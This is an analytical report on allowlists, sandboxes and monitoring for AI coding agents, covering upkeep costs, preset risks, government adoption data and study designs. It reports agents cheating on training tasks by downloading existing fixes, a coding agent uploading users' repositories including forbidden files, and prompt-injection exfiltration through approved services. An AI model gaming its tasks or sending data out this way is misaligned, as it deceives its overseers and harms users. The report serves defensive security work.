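1. **Record.** The company runs typical work and logs its traffic without blocking it. The proxy that Zarov and colleagues built has an audit mode, which logs what a policy would refuse. An early version of Docker's sandboxes, described in Docker's *Network policies*, logged each host, the rule that matched, the number of requests and the time of the latest one.
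2. **Review.** Somebody decides which of the recorded destinations the work really needs, and whether an entry can name a path or a method instead of a whole site.
3. **Approve.** Somebody with the authority to do so adds the entry. Docker's *Organization policies* reserves this for administrators, while developers may restrict access further but never loosen it. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) lets an organisation keep one shared list for all its repositories.
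4. **Expire.** A temporary exception should end without anyone having to remember it. North Pole Security's *Announcing Santa 2026.1* gives an example from a tool that controls which programs can run on a Mac. A user can switch the machine into monitor mode for a limited time, after which it returns to lockdown.
5. **Remove.** A log that shows when the agent last used each destination helps the company find surplus entries, which cause no failures.

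The review step is necessary because a log also records what an agent should not have done. Zarov and colleagues trained their model partly on fixing bugs in public software, where the real fix is already online. In one audit, agents had cheated in 24 of 66 sessions by downloading the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. An allowlist copied from the log would have permitted these downloads.

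Setting up a task often meant downloading code and packages, so cutting off the network wasn't always possible. Instead, each sandbox has its own policy. A proxy checks each request against an ordered list of rules that allow or deny particular hosts, paths and methods, then against presets for common package registries, and refuses anything that matches neither. Setup runs under one policy. Before the agent's first command, the system switches to a tighter one and closes every connection opened under the old policy, so entries needed only for setup expire automatically.

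Even with presets, the researchers had to write rules for particular tasks. The public registry for the Go programming language will serve a later version of the project that the agent is supposed to fix. Because "an open network leaks the fix, and a blocked one limits capabilities", they had to deny that project and its copies by name, in rules that come before the Go preset.

### The convenience of a preset

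Codex and Docker's sandboxes both let users start with an empty list, a ready-made list or unrestricted access. Docker's *Local policy* calls these options Locked Down, Balanced and Open. The Balanced list covers model providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services, which is more than almost any one task needs.

The supplier of a preset allowlist does much of the upkeep but also decides what to add. Since version 0.35.0, Docker's Balanced list has included Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file storage service, through an entry that matches every customer's storage address. This probably prevents some failed downloads, but it also gives an agent using that preset somewhere to send stolen files.

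A preset's name can also be misleading. Docker supplies kits for particular agents, and a kit's network rules apply even under the Locked Down preset. In its cloud sandboxes, Docker applies the Open policy by default and combines the allow rules of all the policies in force, so adding the Balanced policy restricts nothing until somebody switches Open off.

Individual users also widen allowlists for convenience. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, OpenCode, saves a pattern when a user answers "always allow". The pattern covers other uses of the same command, such as every way of committing code to a project, so it allows more than the command the user saw, but much less than every command.

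### How much labour a list takes

Neither Davidovich and colleagues nor Zarov and colleagues report how many new entries people requested, how long approval took or how many hours staff spent on the lists. The documentation from OpenAI, Docker and GitHub doesn't give these figures either. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 sets of training tasks, but these covered many kinds of fault, including broken grading, so that total doesn't measure the upkeep of network rules.

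Google's experience with allowlists of programs on staff computers suggests that upkeep can take a lot of work. In slides from 2024, North Pole Security reports that most of the computers in Google's deployment of Santa refused any program that wasn't approved. It calls maintaining the allowlists "not feasible at scale" and describes a system in which users voted on programs instead. The comparison with agents is rough, because programs on staff computers may change more or less often than the sites that agents need.

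To see what drives the labour, suppose a company runs agents on 200 projects. Each project needs six destinations, four shared by all projects and two of its own. Each entry takes someone 15 minutes twice a year. In the last row, a supplier maintains a preset of 205 domains that covers the shared destinations and one of each project's own.

| How the company keeps its lists | Entries it maintains | Hours a year | Destinations each agent can reach |
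|---|---|---|---|
| A separate list for each project | 1,200 | 600 | 6 |
| One list for all projects | 404 | 202 | 404 |
| A shared core, plus each project's own entries | 404 | 202 | 6 |
| The preset, plus each project's remaining entry | 200 | 100 | 206 |

If entries need attention twice as often, the hours double in every row. Doubling the number of projects doubles the hours for separate lists and nearly doubles them for a shared core.

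The shared core takes no more labour than a single list and gives each agent only what it needs. Existing products can support this, since Docker can limit a rule to one sandbox and GitHub can combine an organisation's list with a repository's own. Compared with the shared core, the preset saves about 100 hours a year but gives every agent 200 destinations it doesn't need. Whether the saved time justifies the extra access depends on what those destinations allow an agent to do.

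### Counting failures and labour together

Researchers could measure the lost work by running the same tasks with a narrow list for each task, with a preset and with open access, while keeping the agents' rights and file access the same. This would cost roughly $10,000, plus the work of writing the narrow lists. The estimate is based on the study by Davidovich and colleagues, in which three attempts by all twelve agents at all 89 tasks cost about $3,000 in total under the open policy and $4,000 under the strictest.

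Measuring upkeep would take longer, because the tasks in a benchmark don't change. A company would have to assign similar projects to the three kinds of access for several months. It would need to log every refusal, every request for a new entry, the time people spent on each, and every unused entry. It would also have to count failed tasks, because a team can spend less time on the list by letting more tasks fail.

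## What have organisations gained from allowlisting?

Companies that accept an allowlist's failed tasks and upkeep expect fewer security incidents in return. Agents are too new to have much of a record, but application allowlisting, an older practice that lets a computer run only approved programs, has one. There is fairly good evidence on how organisations introduce application allowlists and how many do so, but much less on how many attacks the lists stop.

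### Lists of approved programs

NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (SP 800-167; Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) sets out the US government's advice. Antivirus software uses a denylist of known malware, whereas an application allowlist can also stop malware nobody has seen before. Sedgewick and colleagues expect a properly configured allowlist to stop most malware from running, but give no measurements.

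An entry can identify a program in several ways.

| What the entry checks | Its weakness |
|---|---|
| The folder the program is in | Anything that someone puts in that folder can run |
| The publisher's identity | The publisher's other programs can run too, as can old versions with known flaws |
| A cryptographic hash of the file | The entry stops matching when the publisher updates the program |

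A company that allowlists a whole domain for its agent makes much the same trade-off as one that allowlists a publisher. The entry rarely needs updating, but it permits things that nobody has looked at.

Many products save work by letting an administrator name trusted updaters. Anything a trusted updater installs is added to the allowlist automatically, so an attacker who takes over the updater can get their own program approved. The package mirror creates a similar problem for agents.

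Sedgewick and colleagues advise organisations to introduce a list in five phases.

1. **Initiate.** Decide which computers need a list and which threats it should stop.
2. **Design.** Choose how entries identify programs, and which updaters and publishers to trust.
3. **Test.** Try a prototype away from real work. Install updates, alter approved programs and look for easy ways around the list.
4. **Deploy.** Start with a small number of computers, fix what breaks, then extend the list to the rest.
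5. **Manage.** Keep the entries current and test regularly that the list still works.

Sedgewick and colleagues recommend running the list in audit mode, which only logs, before enforcing it. They also advise building the first list from a clean computer, because any malware already on the machine would otherwise end up on the list.

An allowlist left in audit mode blocks nothing, but the organisation can still benefit from the product. For example, it can get an inventory of the software on its computers and, after an attack, search its other computers for the same malicious file.

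### Adoption in the Australian government

Australia has unusually good data on adoption. Its cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), recommends eight basic security measures, the Essential Eight, including application control. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) reports the results of a survey that 180 federal entities answered, a participation rate of 94%. Each measure has maturity levels from 0 to 3. The table shows the share of entities at Level 2 or higher.

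| | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| All eight measures | 25% | 15% | 22% |

The directorate made Level 2 harder to reach in November 2023, so the fall in 2023–24 doesn't mean that a fifth of government entities stopped using allowlists. Entities now had to review their rules every year and apply Microsoft's recommended list of programs to block, which only Level 3 had required before. An entity could drop below Level 2 without changing anything. The standard stayed the same in 2024–25, so the rise from 36% to 48%, or roughly twenty more entities, is a fairer comparison.

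The directorate tightened the rules partly because attackers were increasingly "living off the land", which means using legitimate programs already on the victim's computer. An ordinary application allowlist can't stop an attacker who runs only approved programs, so the Australian government found that it needed a denylist as well. Microsoft's list names legitimate programs that attackers can use to get around application control.

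The 48% may also include entities that don't enforce an allowlist, because entities assess themselves and can count a different control if it gives equivalent protection. The figure covers all 180 respondents, of which 101 have had to reach Level 2 since July 2022.

This series may not last much longer. In October 2026 the agency launched a successor to the Essential Eight. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials* describes it as a set of chapters for different kinds of technology. The first three cover office systems, industrial equipment and cloud services, and there is separate guidance on AI. The agency will maintain both frameworks for now, but iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reports that it will eventually retire the Essential Eight. The new framework rates each area of an organisation separately, according to Information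 Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), so its results may be hard to compare with the old ones. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, told the magazine that the new framework is about "whether your security actually works" rather than whether organisations have ticked the box, as the old one was.

### Adoption and incidents

Neither Sedgewick and colleagues nor the Australian survey measures how many intrusions application control prevented. Incident counts are a doubtful substitute. The Australian Signals Directorate responded to 406 incidents reported by government entities in 2023–24 and 408 in 2024–25, although application control became much more common between those two years.

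Application control may have prevented incidents even if the number reported did not fall. Only 35% of entities said they reported at least half of the incidents they saw. Many incidents, such as password theft, need no unapproved program, so application control would not have stopped them. The number of attempts may also have changed. If attackers double their attempts and a new control stops half of those that would have succeeded, the number of incidents stays the same.

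The following year's figures have the same problem. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) reports that the agency responded to 1,524 incidents nationwide in 2025–26, up 21.6%. Incidents targeting the federal government or critical infrastructure rose from 461 to 576. The defence minister, Richard Marles, wrote that AI had let attackers find and exploit flaws faster. The agency also issued more than 4,400 warnings of possible malicious activity, an increase of almost 80%, so it may have been detecting a larger share of incidents. More attacks and better detection both raise the count, regardless of how well allowlisting works.

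Better detection has already distorted another of the agency's measures. The share of government servers with effective website encryption fell by 3% in 2024–25, mostly because the agency had become better at finding badly encrypted servers.

### What carries over to agents

The advice about introducing a list applies to AI agents almost unchanged. The software company can log its agent's requests before blocking any, start with one team, and test the list after every update.

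When a company approves an agent, it knows much less about what the program will do than it would with an ordinary application. Andrea Pomaranski, an engineer at the allowlisting vendor ThreatLocker, contrasts agents with word processors in *Applying ThreatLocker to agentic AI tools*. A word processor opens documents and does little else, while a coding agent may in one session start a server, write files in several projects, query a database and contact its model provider. Pomaranski compares the agent to "a user with broad system access".

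The contrast isn't absolute, since attackers also find new uses for approved programs, a technique called living off the land. But a word processor is only misused this way when someone attacks the computer, whereas an agent chooses new uses for its tools during ordinary work, even without an attacker.

An agent also writes its own programs. Sedgewick and colleagues observe that some products can't permit or block individual scripts, only all the scripts in a language. If the software company uses such a product and approves Python for its agent, application control restricts the agent very little, and the company must rely on its file and network rules.

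Sedgewick and colleagues found application allowlists most practical on centrally managed computers that do the same work every day. They considered allowlists infeasible for many mobile phones because people constantly install new apps. In this respect, an agent is more like a phone than an office computer. For phones, they suggested a company app store, where the company approves an app once and every employee can then install it.

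A central list of permitted MCP servers works in much the same way. The main difference is that a hash would reveal a change to a program on the company's own computers, but an operator can change a remote server while its name and address stay the same.

### Central lists for agents

Companies can now manage agents' permissions centrally instead of leaving each employee to choose. GitHub and Docker offer rules that cover a whole organisation, though malformed policy files can leave such rules unenforced. Anthropic lets Claude Cowork administrators decide which local MCP servers to enable, since these run outside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can also list the folders that employees may open to Claude.

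PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026), a guide from a security company, sorts Cowork's settings into three levels of caution.

| What Cowork can use | Most functions | Balanced | Locked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access from the sandbox | Yes | Package managers, plus domains the company adds | No |
| Connectors to other services | Those the company adds | Those the company adds | No |
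| Plug-ins | Yes | Those the company chooses | No |
| Local folders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Web search stays on even at the strictest level, so the agent can still read pages an attacker has written. Since May 2026, administrators have been able to limit which sites Cowork fetches when it processes search results.

PromptArmor also found that a setting meant to block the browser extension on certain sites didn't appear to restrict access in its tests. PromptArmor issued more than 100 alerts about changes to Claude in the first half of 2026, so a company that checked its settings in January could be using a quite different product by June.

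ThreatLocker sells another layer of control that works outside the agent's own software. It offers ready-made policies for Claude Code, Claude Cowork, Codex and Google's Antigravity, and one that approves 19 MCP servers, including Gmail, GitHub and WhatsApp. Pomaranski advises companies to run the policies in a monitoring mode first and to remove from that last policy any servers they don't use.

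Docker's organisation-wide rules cover networks, files, credentials and MCP tools. In *AI Agent Governance*, Roy and Narang test the network and file rules in a demonstration featuring a bank administrator. A demonstration can show that a rule blocks a forbidden request, but not how often customers' agents make such requests.

Companies can buy and configure these products, but Pomaranski gives no incident rates from ThreatLocker's customers, and PromptArmor gives none from companies that follow its three levels. A useful survey of adoption would also have to separate companies that have only installed such controls from those that have turned on blocking, and state who was surveyed.

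### First-hand accounts from AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic both use agents heavily and have described the effects of their own limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's network rules blocked an agent's direct connection to the internet but did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because the route through the package mirror was still open.

Anthropic's clearest measured gain is convenience. Its sandbox removed most permission prompts, and a tight enough boundary lets an agent run unattended. Anthropic also reports that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to consider a year earlier. It says this access has made its developers more productive, and argues that companies can justify such access only if something limits the possible damage.

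If other companies respond in the same way, much of their benefit will be extra work from their agents rather than extra safety. Suppose an allowlist halves the risk of an incident per task and the company then gives its agents three times as many tasks. The company will have 50% more incidents, even though the list works and the company may be much better off.

### What isolation hides

Containment can also hide an agent from the people who are supposed to monitor it. Large companies commonly install endpoint-monitoring software on employees' computers to look for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine that contains Claude also blocks the monitoring software, which can detect that a virtual machine is running but not what Claude is doing there.

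This also limits application allowlisting. ThreatLocker's policy for Cowork allows Claude and Hyper-V, the Windows component that runs the virtual machine. A control on the host computer can allow or block Hyper-V, but it probably can't distinguish between the programs running inside the virtual machine.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs. Administrators can retrieve the logs only afterwards, so they can investigate a leak but may be too late to stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. PromptArmor recommends turning the logs on at all three of its levels, since they don't limit what the user can do.

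The logs may not reveal a leak either. Anthropic warns that if planted instructions cause an agent to send data through an approved service, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". It therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it, although this adds a delay and misses some attacks.

The loss of visibility also makes the benefits of containment harder to measure. Suppose the software company moves its agents into virtual machines and then receives fewer alerts from its endpoint software. The agents may be causing less trouble, or the software may be detecting less of it.

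### A year without incidents

A company's lack of incidents since adopting an allowlist is weak evidence that the list works, even if the company notices every incident. Suppose that each team using agents has a 2% chance of a serious incident in a year, and that a good allowlist would halve it. A company with 50 such teams would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of a year without incidents if it had no allowlist, and a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) if it had one.

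Companies don't notice every incident. Roy and Narang describe how, in July 2026, a researcher known as Cereblab intercepted traffic from the coding agent Grok Build and found a background process uploading the user's repository to Google's cloud storage. About 5.1 GiB of a 12 GB test repository had left the machine when the recording stopped, and the upload was still running. The traffic included fake secrets that the researcher had planted. In a follow-up test, the upload included files the agent had been told not to read. The whole-repository uploads stopped on July 13.

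Before Cereblab examined Grok Build's traffic, a company using the tool could have believed nothing was wrong. A strict network allowlist might have blocked the upload, or at least recorded the attempt. But ThreatLocker's policy for Claude Code includes a general address for Google's cloud storage, which would probably let a similar upload through.

### Measuring the effect

To find out what allowlists achieve, companies would have to compare incident rates before and after adoption, or between similar teams with and without a list. A before-and-after comparison is difficult because attackers, models and the agents' work also change over that period. A comparison between teams is biased if teams decide for themselves whether to use a list, since careful teams are probably more likely to use one.

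The phased deployment that Sedgewick and colleagues recommend could avoid both problems. A company that plans to start with a few teams can pick them at random. Until the other teams get their allowlists, they serve as a comparison group that faces the same attackers in the same months. The company should count incidents per thousand tasks, in case teams with a list give their agents more to do. It should also use evidence that the sandbox doesn't hide, such as the network traffic leaving each team's machines.

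Serious incidents are rare, so a single company would struggle to learn much from its own. At the rates supposed above, 2% without a list and 1% with one, the study would need about 2,300 teams in each group for a year. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies have that many teams, so many companies would have to pool their results.

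Drills would give an answer sooner. The company could plant harmless instructions and a fake secret where each team's agent will read them, then check whether the agent sends the secret out. If the secret leaked in 20% of drills without an allowlist and 10% with one, about 200 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The drills would cover only attacks the testers had thought of, so the company would still need the pooled records of real incidents to learn about others.
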